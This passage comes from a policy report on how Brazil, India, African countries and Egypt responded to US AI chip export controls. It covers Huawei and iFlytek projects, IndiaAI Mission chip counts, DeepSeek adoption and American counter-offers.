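| Alibaba (worldwide price) | $14.10 |
| Tencent | $24.00 |
| Microsoft | $32.60 |
| Huawei | $34.10 |
| Amazon | $40.50 |

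Tencent charges 41% less than Amazon, though the services differ in backup and included tools. Gustavo Silva, technology director of EDS, a Brazilian company that sells Tencent's services, said customers choose Tencent because American cloud prices have risen with spending on AI. He has an interest in saying so, but EDS also works with American suppliers.

Huawei is the third-largest cloud provider in Latin America, behind Amazon and Microsoft, according to the research firm IDC. Price is a poor explanation for its position, since it charges more than Microsoft. Folha points to its government contracts and its hybrid service, which lets customers keep some of their work on their own machines. These advantages concern ease of access rather than price, and have little to do with chip rules.

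Storage prices and cloud growth are also weak evidence about AI chips. Examples of Tencent's technology in Brazil include face recognition for São Paulo state's data-processing company and a trial of palm scanning on the Federal District's metro. Neither necessarily involves a large cluster of AI chips.

### Huawei hardware in public projects

Chinese AI chips are a more recent possibility. In June 2026, at a technology conference in Rio de Janeiro, Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, confirmed that Huawei was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in the region. He gave no timetable and said the Ascend 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China, according to Patrick. Huawei was considering the Brazilian market even though companies there could then import Nvidia chips without an American licence.

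In July, Brazil signed the founding document of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is based in Shanghai. The agreement concerns governance and open models and does not commit Brazil to buying Chinese chips.

The government took a larger step on 20 August, when it announced a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek. The National Education and Research Network (RNP), which connects Brazilian universities, will spend 1.276 billion reais (about $246 million) on it over five years, more than the 959 million reais set aside for the supercomputer. The partners plan to train Brazilian specialists, develop a Portuguese language model and build software that Brazil controls. Vilela gives July 2027 as the starting date.

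The government announced the Huawei project and the supercomputer on the same day, and the money for the Huawei project came from a surplus in the supercomputer's budget, according to Folha. A failure to get American chips therefore did not lead the government to Huawei. In mid-November RNP said it was still adjusting the memorandum, so the licence requirement could change the terms.

The announcement did not specify the chips, but a centre built by Huawei would most likely use its Ascend chips. If RNP spent half the budget on them at $20,000 each, it would get about 6,000, or 0.4% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. As with Malaysia's sovereign AI project, Huawei could probably fill the order.

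The only clear movement toward Chinese chips since the rule took effect involves Serpro, the state company that runs much of the federal government's computing. On 3 December, Machado da Costa (2026) reported in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* that Serpro had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating its installation in federal infrastructure. The timing is consistent with the exclusion view, and Serpro is the kind of buyer the rule is most likely to affect, because it handles government data and the exemption for American companies does not cover it.

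But Serpro was already negotiating within two weeks of the rule, which suggests that it began the tests earlier. Its need for AI computing also predates the rule. In October, Queiroz's *Serpro prepara rede nacional de data centers* described plans for a 12-megawatt centre in Brasília with GPUs and liquid cooling, under a procurement number that apparently dates from 2024. A week before the rule, Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* listed Huawei with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies whose technology the federal administration already used.

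The licence requirement may have made Serpro more eager to sign, or improved Huawei's position in the talks. Evidence that Serpro had planned to buy Nvidia chips and abandoned the plan after 16 November would support the exclusion view much more strongly than the date of a newspaper report does.

### Tariffs and technological sovereignty

Brazil had other reasons to distrust American suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and linked it to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. After seeing Washington use trade to influence a court case, Brazil's government may want a second source of computing whatever the chip rules are. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which affected Brazilians and other foreigners, could have had the same effect.

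On 20 August Lula said the Huawei project was meant to avoid technological dependence on a single country, which Folha took to mean the United States. The next day he said Brazil would depend on "neither China nor the United States" for AI. These remarks only weakly support the resentment version of the exclusion view, because a desire to avoid dependence could come from the tariffs, the chip rules or neither.

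The desire is much older than the AI Diffusion Rule. From 1984 until the early 1990s, Brazil reserved much of its computer market for domestic companies. The national AI plan that includes the supercomputer dates from July 2024, six months before the United States put Brazil in the middle tier. Under the same policy, a Brazilian institute is working with partners in Barcelona on chips based on the open RISC-V architecture, which Harithas had suggested as a route for countries seeking a "Third Way". The science ministry expects that work to take 10 to 15 years, so Brazil will have to buy its AI chips from foreign designers until then.

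Bjorn Beam, a former CIA officer who works for the Spanish consultancy Arcano Research, told Folha that Brazil's Chinese deals could also put off American investors, because the White House favours members of Pax Silica. Argentina, a member, has secured a $7 billion American financing package for minerals, energy and infrastructure. Brazil is not a member, and it signed up to China's rival organisation four months before BIS put it on the list.

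## India's response

Unlike Brazil, India belongs to Pax Silica, and BIS left it off the November 2026 list. India was in the middle tier in January 2025 and had as much reason as Brazil to resent the ranking, but it is a rival of China. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops on the disputed Himalayan border in June 2020, and the government has been wary of Chinese technology companies ever since. If India had turned to Chinese suppliers anyway, that would have been strong evidence for the exclusion view. The fact that it did not is weaker evidence against the view, because India had its own reasons to avoid them.

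### Reactions to the middle tier

The Indian government's first response to the AI Diffusion Rule was mild. Official sources told an Indian news agency, "We are evaluating the impact," according to Rediff Money's *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025).

Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls* quotes Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian technology company HCL, who compared the American rule to the space and nuclear embargoes India had faced. He said India had overcome those by developing its own technology and should now design its own AI chips on the open RISC-V architecture. He did not propose buying Chinese chips, and warned that China might restrict its technology too.

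Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little short-term harm from the US export limits. He thought India was well placed to get licences because it neither re-exported AI chips nor manufactured them on a large scale. He still called the policy a "double-edged sword", and said the industry had taken its concerns to India's IT ministry (India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports*).

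The warning about China came more from American companies. Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, wrote that the rule would give China "a strategic advantage" in spreading its AI, and named India among the friends of the United States in the middle tier. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*, by an economist in New Delhi, quotes Smith but predicts instead that Washington will grant or withhold chip permits to bring countries into line.

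### Enough chips, on American terms

Indian analysts mostly agreed that the caps were generous. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises computing, models and start-ups, was then aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 chips. Sahu and Rao (2025) pointed out in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, written for the Takshashila Institution, that a single approved operator could have installed 320,000 H100s by 2027. *Computational Resource Control*, from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, proposed a stricter way of counting total processing performance (TPP) that would have halved the country cap to about 25,000 H100s, which was still more than the Mission planned to install.

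Sahu and Rao worried more about the conditions Washington would attach to approval. They thought Washington would not approve a large Indian operator unless New Delhi first gave assurances on security and foreign policy. The operator would also have to remove Chinese companies from its supply chain. Once it had built its data centres around American technology, switching to Huawei would be "costly and impractical". On this account the rule would have tied Indian companies more closely to the United States, as the leverage view predicts, and made India less independent.

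Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed* (2025) raised another concern, that the engineering offices many foreign companies run in India might have had to wait for chips as the country approached its cap. Work and skilled staff could then have moved to top-tier countries.

The Takshashila Institution also objected to the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require AI chips to report their location, because it would put even friendly countries under surveillance. The institution wanted India to develop a basic ability to make its own AI chips, but considered rapid progress highly unlikely because India relies on foreign software and machinery.

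### Bargaining with Washington

India tried to improve its position through diplomacy. On 13 February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump announced the TRUST initiative, which included a plan to build American AI infrastructure in India faster. In April, the think tank Carnegie India brought together companies, lawyers and officials from both countries to discuss it.

*The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that the participants accepted the case for stopping chip smuggling but wanted the caps to be based on a country's population, AI use and "friendliness" to the United States, a formula that would have suited India well. An executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed its cap soon, because demand was growing for newer chips, which would use up the cap faster.

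Washington dropped the rule three weeks later. It had many other critics, so India's lobbying may have made little difference.

The tariffs that followed were a far more serious grievance than the ranking. In August 2025, Trump raised the tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Despite this grievance, India negotiated with the United States rather than turning to Chinese suppliers. In the *United States India Joint Statement* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), issued in February 2026, the two countries promised to "significantly increase" trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years, though that total includes oil, aircraft and coal. Aryan reports that India agreed to end import licensing that delayed or limited purchases of American computer and telecoms goods, and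 the South Asian Herald adds that the framework covers cooperation on export controls.

Nine months later, India was not among the five countries listed in Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). Good relations may have helped, but they don't fully explain this, because Malaysia signed its own trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 and BIS still listed it. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, said the four Southeast Asian countries faced curbs because they had served as transshipment networks. Chandak had made a similar argument in January 2025, saying India would do well because it did not re-export chips.

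### American chips in the IndiaAI Mission

IndiaAI, which runs the Mission, has published a list of the chips that 14 companies are approved to supply. Some of these chips may not be installed yet.

| Designer | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 36,861 | 82% |
| Google | 5,548 | 12% |
| AMD | 1,224 | 3% |
| Amazon | 1,200 | 3% |
| Intel | 248 | Under 1% |
| Any Chinese company | 0 | 0% |

The Nvidia total includes 16,496 H100s, 7,916 H200s and 8,192 of the newer B200s. Together they equal about 43,000 H100s by Harithas's conversion rate for the B200, a number that even the abandoned country cap would have allowed.

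The government counted 38,231 chips in March 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). A later trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, put the total at 62,000 and the eventual target at 200,000.

Private companies have bigger plans. Nvidia agreed to supply chips for a one-gigawatt data centre that the conglomerate Reliance is building at Jamnagar, and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro has announced a joint venture with Nvidia for another site of similar size (Business Standard, *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI*, 2026). The cloud company Yotta has said it will spend over $2 billion on more than 20,000 Nvidia chips.

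In August 2026 Yotta was also preparing to order 45,000 GB300s and 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The GB300s alone would equal about 170,000 H100s, more than three times the old country cap. Under the 2025 rule, Yotta could have bought them only as an approved operator, under the conditions that Sahu and Rao described. The order was not yet final, and the largest binding Indian order for Vera Rubin chips at that point was for 9,000.

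India also shows that chips can be scarce without a licence requirement. Indian founders told Business Standard in November 2026 that GPUs were hard to get, and Nvidia's chief executive had said in August that demand far exceeded supply. Yet a month before, a senior official had complained of "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

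Both could be true if founders want large numbers of the latest chips while the Mission's older ones sit unused. By August the government had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised GPU time for 237 projects (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)). That would keep each of the 38,231 chips reported in March busy for only about ten days, although the developers of the largest models may have a separate allotment.

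To put idle chips to use, officials plan to encourage the Mission's suppliers to sell computing power at commercial rates to anyone in the world. This could cause trouble with Washington. If Chinese companies rent much of that computing power, the supplier could pass the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s and need a licence for new chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already named India as a place where smuggling might move next.

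### Limits on Chinese companies

Chinese suppliers had little chance of winning this business even before the AI Diffusion Rule. India left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021, and telecoms operators must buy new equipment from sources the government trusts. Participants at the Carnegie India meeting suggested similar vetting for data centres' power equipment. Alibaba closed its cloud data centres in Mumbai in 2024 and opened AI-focused ones in Brazil two years later.

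India has also banned more than 300 apps and services linked to China since 2020, including TikTok and WeChat, according to Kowatek's *India lauds Chinese AI lab DeepSeek*. A buyer who chose Huawei hardware for a government project would have had to explain why it was acceptable in a data centre but not in a phone network.

### DeepSeek on Indian servers

The government was much more relaxed about Chinese models. On 30 January 2025, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India would soon host DeepSeek's model on its own servers. His teams had already worked out how many servers it needed, according to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025).

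India announced that it would host DeepSeek's model 15 days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, but the minister's remarks suggest that the motive was low cost. He was answering critics who thought India spent too little on AI, and he praised DeepSeek for building a powerful model for $5.5 million. Hosting the model in India would address the main security objection by keeping users' data out of China. India had planned to host Meta's Llama in the same way.

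Yotta responded within days with myShakti, a chatbot that ran a DeepSeek model on 128 Nvidia H100s in the company's own data centre. Yotta's chairman called it an answer to Vaishnaw's "clarion call" (Outlook Business' *Hiranandani's Yotta starts AI chatbot by deploying DeepSeek on Indian servers*). The China Media Project, a research group, found that myShakti used a smaller model rather than the full R1. It also tested a DeepSeek model offered by Krutrim, the AI company of the Indian ride-hailing group Ola. Yotta and Krutrim both adopted DeepSeek's models without buying anything from China.

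Many Indians also used DeepSeek's own app. India accounted for 15.6% of its first 16 million downloads, or about 2.5 million, according to Outlook Business' *India becomes Chinese AI platform DeepSeek's largest base of new users*. That was the largest share of any country, but slightly less than India's share of the world's population.

The welcome had limits. In the same weeks, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools for official work, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek (The Express Tribune, 2025). Participants at the Carnegie India meeting wanted the United States to promise that export controls would not apply to open models, so that Indian developers could keep building on trusted American ones rather than have to rely on "untrusted but accessible" alternatives. This is a version of the exclusion argument, but they feared restrictions on open models, which the 2025 rule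 had exempted.

### Free American subscriptions

American companies then matched DeepSeek's price. In July 2025, Perplexity offered a free year of its paid search service to customers of Airtel, one of India's two largest mobile operators. In October, Google offered customers of the other, Reliance's Jio, 18 free months of its AI Pro plan. In November, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees (less than $5) a month.

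These offers also solved the problem of payment, since a Jio customer could claim Google's plan through his phone company without an international bank card. It is unclear how much the offers increased use, because many people who accepted them would otherwise have used the free version of ChatGPT. The first OpenAI subscriptions began to expire in November 2026, so renewals will show how many users are willing to pay for the service.

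The offers support the price-and-access view, because American companies defended a huge market by cutting prices and working with local distributors. But the offers were for chatbot users. An Indian start-up that sends millions of requests a month pays by the token, so it still has reason to compare Qwen with the American models.

### Indian models on American chips

The IndiaAI Mission has selected 20 proposals for home-grown models. Those already released include two language models from the Bengaluru company Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen. The government says the aim is to depend less on foreign technology.

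That independence does not extend to the hardware. Nvidia designed most of the Mission's chips, and in August 2026 it bought a stake in Sarvam, its first investment in an Indian company. If Washington restricted chip sales to India, Sarvam could keep running its existing models but would struggle to train larger ones. Vaishnaw wants an Indian GPU by 2029. Business Standard reported that he was already discussing partnerships for one in January 2025.

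The ranking probably strengthened a policy that India would have followed anyway. India approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, ten months before the ranking, and its preference for building its own technology goes back to the embargoes that Chowdhry remembered. However, the Takshashila Institution suggested that the GPU plan could be seen as a response to American attempts to control the technology. The plan's timing fits that explanation, and MP-IDSA also expected the controls to speed up domestic development.

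### Whether other countries could do the same

India responded to its ranking by bargaining for better treatment and investing more in its own AI. Few countries can bargain as India did. American companies want access to its more than one billion customers, and Washington wants it as a counterweight to China, so India could ask for better terms without threatening to buy from Huawei. Malaysia has a smaller market, and a Huawei tender may be one of the few threats it can make. Many middle-tier countries also lack the engineers and money to train national models.

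India's avoidance of Chinese chips is weak evidence of what Brazil or Malaysia would do. India bought almost none before the ranking, for reasons of national security, and would probably have kept avoiding them whatever BIS did. A country that has no border dispute with China and already runs Huawei's cloud equipment has fewer reasons to refuse a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. India also never needed a licence in practice, so its response is evidence only of whether resentment or the prospect of a cap could push a country toward China.

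The evidence on models applies better to other non-aligned states. India had stronger objections to Chinese technology than almost any of them, but a minister still welcomed DeepSeek within two weeks of R1's release because it was cheap and could run on Indian servers. Governments without those objections should find the same model easier to accept, whatever tier Washington puts them in.

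## African states and Chinese digital infrastructure

African governments were buying Chinese networks and data centres long before Washington restricted any AI chips, and most of them have never needed an American licence for those chips. Much of the continent therefore shows how far Chinese technology can spread without American chip rules. Egypt, however, has needed licences since 2023, and in 2026 Huawei offered to build the Egyptian government an AI data centre.

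### Chinese loans and networks

China introduced the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as the technology part of its Belt and Road programme. In a typical project, a government agrees a plan with a Chinese contractor, often Huawei, and applies to the Export-Import Bank of China for a loan. The bank's cheapest loans generally require at least half of the goods and services to come from China. The contractor builds the site, installs its own equipment, trains local staff and often maintains the site afterwards.

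These loans have typically charged about 2% interest over 20 years, with only interest due for the first five years or so. If a government borrows $100 million on those terms when other lenders would charge 9%, its payments, discounted at 9%, are worth about $49 million today. The loan is therefore equivalent to a 51% discount on the whole project. An American company would struggle to match that by cutting the price of its chips.

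But the terms suit buildings and cables better than AI chips, because after five years the government would still owe the full $100 million and the chips would be nearly due for replacement.

In April 2019, Kenya signed a deal worth 17.5 billion shillings (about $173 million) for a data centre and smart-city systems at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi. Huawei was the contractor and the Export-Import Bank of China was the lender. Senegal opened a government data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, in June 2021, with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. Published costs range from about $18 million to 46 billion CFA francs (about $84 million), perhaps because some include related work. President Macky Sall wanted officials to move government data there from foreign servers to give Senegal more control over it.

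Neither project can have been a response to the American chip controls, which began in October 2022. Senegal went ahead with its project two years after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, according to a widely repeated estimate. The figure is rough and several years old, but Huawei is undisputedly one of the continent's main suppliers. *China’s DeepSeek Chatbot Expansion in Africa Raises Alarms* (2025) describes Huawei's data centres, 5G networks and fibre-optic cables as the foundation of China's current AI push in Africa. The article appeared in ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, which has an interest in warning about China.

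### How the 2025 caps compare with Africa's chips

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are not in any of the country groups that the 2023 chip rules cover, and BIS never enforced the 2025 caps. Even if it had, all three countries would have been well below them.

Complete counts of the AI chips in these countries don't seem to exist, so the best guide is the largest announced project, which belongs to Cassava Technologies. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, runs data centres and fibre networks across Africa. According to Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa*, the project began in June 2025 with the delivery of 3,000 Nvidia chips to South Africa. Another 12,000 were to follow in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over three to four years.

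The South African chips would have used 6% of the country's basic allowance of 50,000 H100s if they are H100s, or 14% if they are the newer B200s, since that many B200s equal about 6,800 H100s. The later deliveries average 3,000 chips per country, so the same percentages apply to Kenya and Nigeria, where the chips were still only planned. Even if all 15,000 chips were B200s, they would have fitted within one country's allowance.

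South Africa certainly has other AI chips, and universities and start-ups elsewhere have small numbers, but there would have to be several times as many of these as Cassava has to bring any of these countries near the limit. The 2025 rule would have inconvenienced Cassava only by requiring a licence, because an order of 3,000 chips was too large for the small-order exemption.

Cassava's progress has been slow even in countries where it needed no American licences. In March 2026, the company was installing its system in South Africa, with four other countries still to come, according to a Cassava press release carried in Platform Africa's *Cassava scales AI infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* (2026). Of those four, only Egypt needed American licences.

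### Electricity, money and connections

ADF reports that African countries outside South Africa are short of computing resources, trained programmers, and cheap, reliable electricity. It counts 49 "AI data centers" in South Africa, 18 in Kenya and 16 in Nigeria, but those totals probably include ordinary data centres with few or no AI chips.

Buying the full 2025 allowance of 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion at an assumed $25,000 per chip, seven times the value of Kenya's Konza deal. With cooling and other equipment, those chips need roughly 70 megawatts, or 3% of Kenya's peak demand of about 2,400 megawatts. Kenya could probably generate that much. But a data centre needs power around the clock, and Nigeria's national grid collapsed about a dozen times in 2024. Operators there keep diesel generators, which make electricity much more expensive.

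The following comparison shows how much borrowing costs and electricity matter. It assumes a $25,000 chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts all year and that the owner pays off in four equal annual instalments.

| Yearly cost of one chip | 6% loan, power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | 15% loan, power at 35 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayments | $7,215 | $8,757 |
| Electricity | $1,226 | $4,292 |
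| Total | $8,441 | $13,049 |

The second owner pays 55% more for the same chip, mostly because of electricity. If the chip is also idle half the time for lack of customers, each useful hour costs that owner about three times what it costs a fully booked competitor.

Switching to Huawei would not solve the problem of expensive power, since its systems use more electricity per calculation than Nvidia's. High power costs give an African company a reason to rent computing abroad or choose a small model. That model might well be Chinese, but the company would be choosing it to save on electricity.

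Africans who rent computing power abroad depend on undersea cables to reach it. In March 2024, damage to four cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted the internet across much of West Africa. An outage like that might make a bank in Lagos want chips in its own city. However, fewer than half of Africans are online, which limits the number of customers who could help pay for local chips.

### American data centres in Africa

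American companies have built cloud regions in South Africa, where power and customers are easier to find. Microsoft opened its first there in 2019, Amazon in 2020 and Google in 2024. The companies sell mostly ordinary computing from these regions and do not publish how many AI chips the regions contain.

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. It was to start at 100 megawatts and eventually grow to a gigawatt. The Biden administration presented it as a model of American AI diplomacy in Africa, but by August 2026 the project had stalled, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report.

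Kenya needed no American licence, so the obstacle was more likely electricity. The project's first phase would have used power equal to about 4% of Kenya's peak demand, and the full gigawatt more than 40%. Meanwhile, Huawei has been courting the Kenyan government with projects in education and health care. If Kenya buys more from Huawei as a result, the cause will be the American project's failure to materialise rather than American export limits.

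### What Africans said about the tiers

African governments said very little in public about their place in the 2025 ranking. In April 2025, while the caps were still pending, African governments meeting in Kigali endorsed a declaration on AI whose most prominent proposal was a $60 billion fund. John Tanui has come about as close to taking a position as any senior Kenyan official, by saying that African countries want both American and Chinese technology.

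African analysts had more to say about DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek R1*, a March Carnegie Endowment commentary, Quansah (2025) took the model as proof that developers can build powerful AI affordably, and argued that lower costs could make adoption in Africa broader and fairer.

This silence is evidence against the idea that resentment at a low ranking drove African governments toward China. The evidence is not conclusive, because officials may have complained to American diplomats rather than to newspapers. But a government that had few AI chips and no plans to buy 50,000 had little reason to be angry about the cap.

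### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt is a better test of the exclusion view because the chip rules apply to it. BIS places Egypt in group D:4, which covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns, so exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips there since November 2023. Officials were supposed to approve most applications. The abandoned 2025 rule also put Egypt in its middle tier. The November 2026 rule did not add Egypt to the list of five countries, but it kept the older licence requirement.

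In April 2026, Huawei released a reference design for AI data centres in North Africa at an event in Egypt, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026).

On 26 August, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid for an Egyptian government tender. Huawei proposed to supply 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training AI models. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, would run finished models in two smaller clusters. Huawei planned to build the system in 12 months. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the system would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government.

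Huawei's partner in the bid was iFlytek, the Chinese AI company also involved in Brazil's Rio de Janeiro project. In a 102-page presentation, the two companies offered to recognise people and vehicles using a national population database, and to show officials a panoramic view of a city on a single screen. One slide of examples carried the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security.

The sale to Egypt would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. It offered them only its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better one. Egypt would get the 950DT, which DeepSeek also wants for its data centre in Inner Mongolia.

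The order is small. If all 2,008 chips were Ascend 950s, they would equal about 1,000 H100s, or 300 of Nvidia's B300s. The 2025 rule's exemption for small orders would have let a single Egyptian buyer import that many American chips in a year, but it never took effect. In practice Egypt needed a licence, whereas Malaysia did not when it first considered Huawei.

Price is unlikely to explain the appeal of the chips themselves. The 1,408 Ascend chips for training have about the same computing power as 209 B300s, but at the prices Epoch AI assumes, they would cost $28 million, compared with $8.4 million for the B300s. Huawei may have offered a large discount, or Egypt may have been more interested in the rest of the package. That included the surveillance software and a finished data centre within a year, which an American chipmaker does not sell together.

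The licence requirement may have added to Huawei's advantage, because American officials can attach conditions when they approve a sale. It was unclear whether they would have restricted how Egypt's police or army used the chips. If Egyptian officials expected such restrictions, the exclusion view would explain part of their interest in Huawei. But none of the reports on the bid attributes that motive to them, and the tender was also open to American companies.

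### The American counter-offer and the Nvidia projects

The State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to compete with Huawei's bid for an AI data center in Egypt. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Egypt was "one of dozens of countries" with which the department was discussing American AI. None of the three companies had confirmed by 27 August that it would take part, and Egypt had not named a winner, according to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026).

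Before Huawei's bid, neither American AI companies nor the Trump administration, in its AI diplomacy, had treated Egypt as an important market. That changed within days of the bid. The administration could put pressure on Cairo by refusing licences for American chips or by invoking its earlier warning of penalties for using Huawei's. Bloomberg could not establish whether officials had raised either option. Egypt also receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid.

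President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September, his first visit in a decade, and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi to expand cooperation on AI. Eight days later, Egypt's communications ministry announced the country's first large AI data centre, worth $1 billion and based on Nvidia technology (Nieuws.nl, *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, took this as a sign that Chinese technology deals in the region are numerous but shallow, while American companies win the large ones.

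The details make the project look less like an American victory over Huawei. It is a joint venture, Africa Data Centres Egypt, between three non-American companies: Vodafone's business division, Cassava and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric (named in ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment*). Cassava had included Egypt in its plans for Nvidia chips in June 2025, 14 months before the news of Huawei's bid. Washington may have sped up the announcement of a plan that already existed.

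Egypt will also have to wait for most of the computing power. The partners expect to have 20 megawatts within three years and hope to reach 200 later, according to tech.africa's *Egypt’s first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn*. They expect the initial phase to attract about $200 million, or $10 million per megawatt. That is roughly the cost of building a data centre without chips, so the number of Nvidia chips depends on funding the partners have not yet announced.

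More importantly, the joint venture is a commercial project, while Huawei was bidding for a government one. According to Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt's First National AI Factory Through Vodafone Business Partnership*, the venture will rent chips to companies and government bodies while keeping their data in Egypt. Some ministries could use that service instead of building their own system, though the army and police might still want a separate one. The government does not appear to have awarded the tender by early December, and on 17 September The Straits Times still described Egypt as a market Huawei was exploring.

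Egypt was also talking to American companies about other projects. Shortly before the $1 billion announcement, the communications minister, Raafat Hendy, discussed a data centre and AI hub with Heka Data and a group of American developers (Telecompaper, *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*). By 24 September his ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups (Whitehead 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*). In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital (XOL Africa 2026, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*). All of these are still plans, and any advanced American chips they involve will need licences.

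Adeli (2026) argues in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that Washington has moved from ranking countries to negotiating with each one, as it did when it gave the United Arab Emirates favoured status in July 2026. Egypt does not yet fit either approach. It is a long-standing American security partner but still needs licences, and it has not received the Emirates' terms.

So far the Egyptian case fits the leverage view somewhat better than the exclusion view. Egypt, a restricted country, invited bids, received one from Huawei, and then announced its largest AI project with American chips. But it may end up buying from both sides, as Brazil's government plans to do. Egypt also got much more American attention after Huawei's bid, which could encourage other governments to invite one. Malaysia's experience should make them cautious, because Washington put the country on the November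 list two months after the press reported its interest in Huawei.

### Selling DeepSeek with Huawei's cloud

Huawei has also been looking for customers among African start-ups, which rarely buy AI chips. In October 2025, Bloomberg described a meeting at the Nairobi offices of Qhala, a company that works on social projects. Harrison Li, the chief solutions architect for Huawei Cloud in sub-Saharan Africa, spoke to technology executives from several countries about DeepSeek. Huawei was selling access to DeepSeek's model together with its own storage and other cloud services, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Surge in Africa Reveals China’s AI Power Grab*, which reproduces the opening of the Bloomberg article.

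Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek's open models help to sell each other. Huawei can host the models without paying for an expensive licence. A start-up that wants a cheap model opens a Huawei Cloud account, pays for the computing, and may then store its customer records there too. Moving those records is harder than replacing the model, so Huawei is more likely than DeepSeek to keep the customer.

The companies present the package as an alternative to Western suppliers such as OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's podcast about the same reporting, *Why African Startups Are Embracing DeepSeek*. Africa Briefing's *DeepSeek takes cheap AI across Africa* reports that the low cost attracts governments as well as start-ups.

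Huawei is unlikely to earn much from this soon. The support desk in Kampala from the earlier example would spend about $31 a month on DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Bloomberg's reporters, quoted by the blogger Tseng, call the strategy a long-term bid for customers, soft power and data. They value Africa's digital economy at about $180 billion, compared with $500 billion for OpenAI alone. The comparison is loose, because a company's valuation reflects many years of expected profits, but it suggests why American companies have been slower to send salespeople to Nairobi.

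American chip rules may have helped to create the package indirectly, by restricting China rather than Kenya. Huawei began working with DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, a couple of years before the October 2025 article, probably after the United States had cut China off from Nvidia's best chips. Those controls gave Chinese developers a reason to make their models work on Huawei's hardware, and that work now makes it easier for Huawei to offer DeepSeek abroad.

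## Who uses Chinese open models, and why

The best-known estimates of Chinese AI use abroad come from Microsoft. In January 2026 it put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and found little use in North America or Europe. The Associated Press, citing the same research, gives figures of about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, and 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger.

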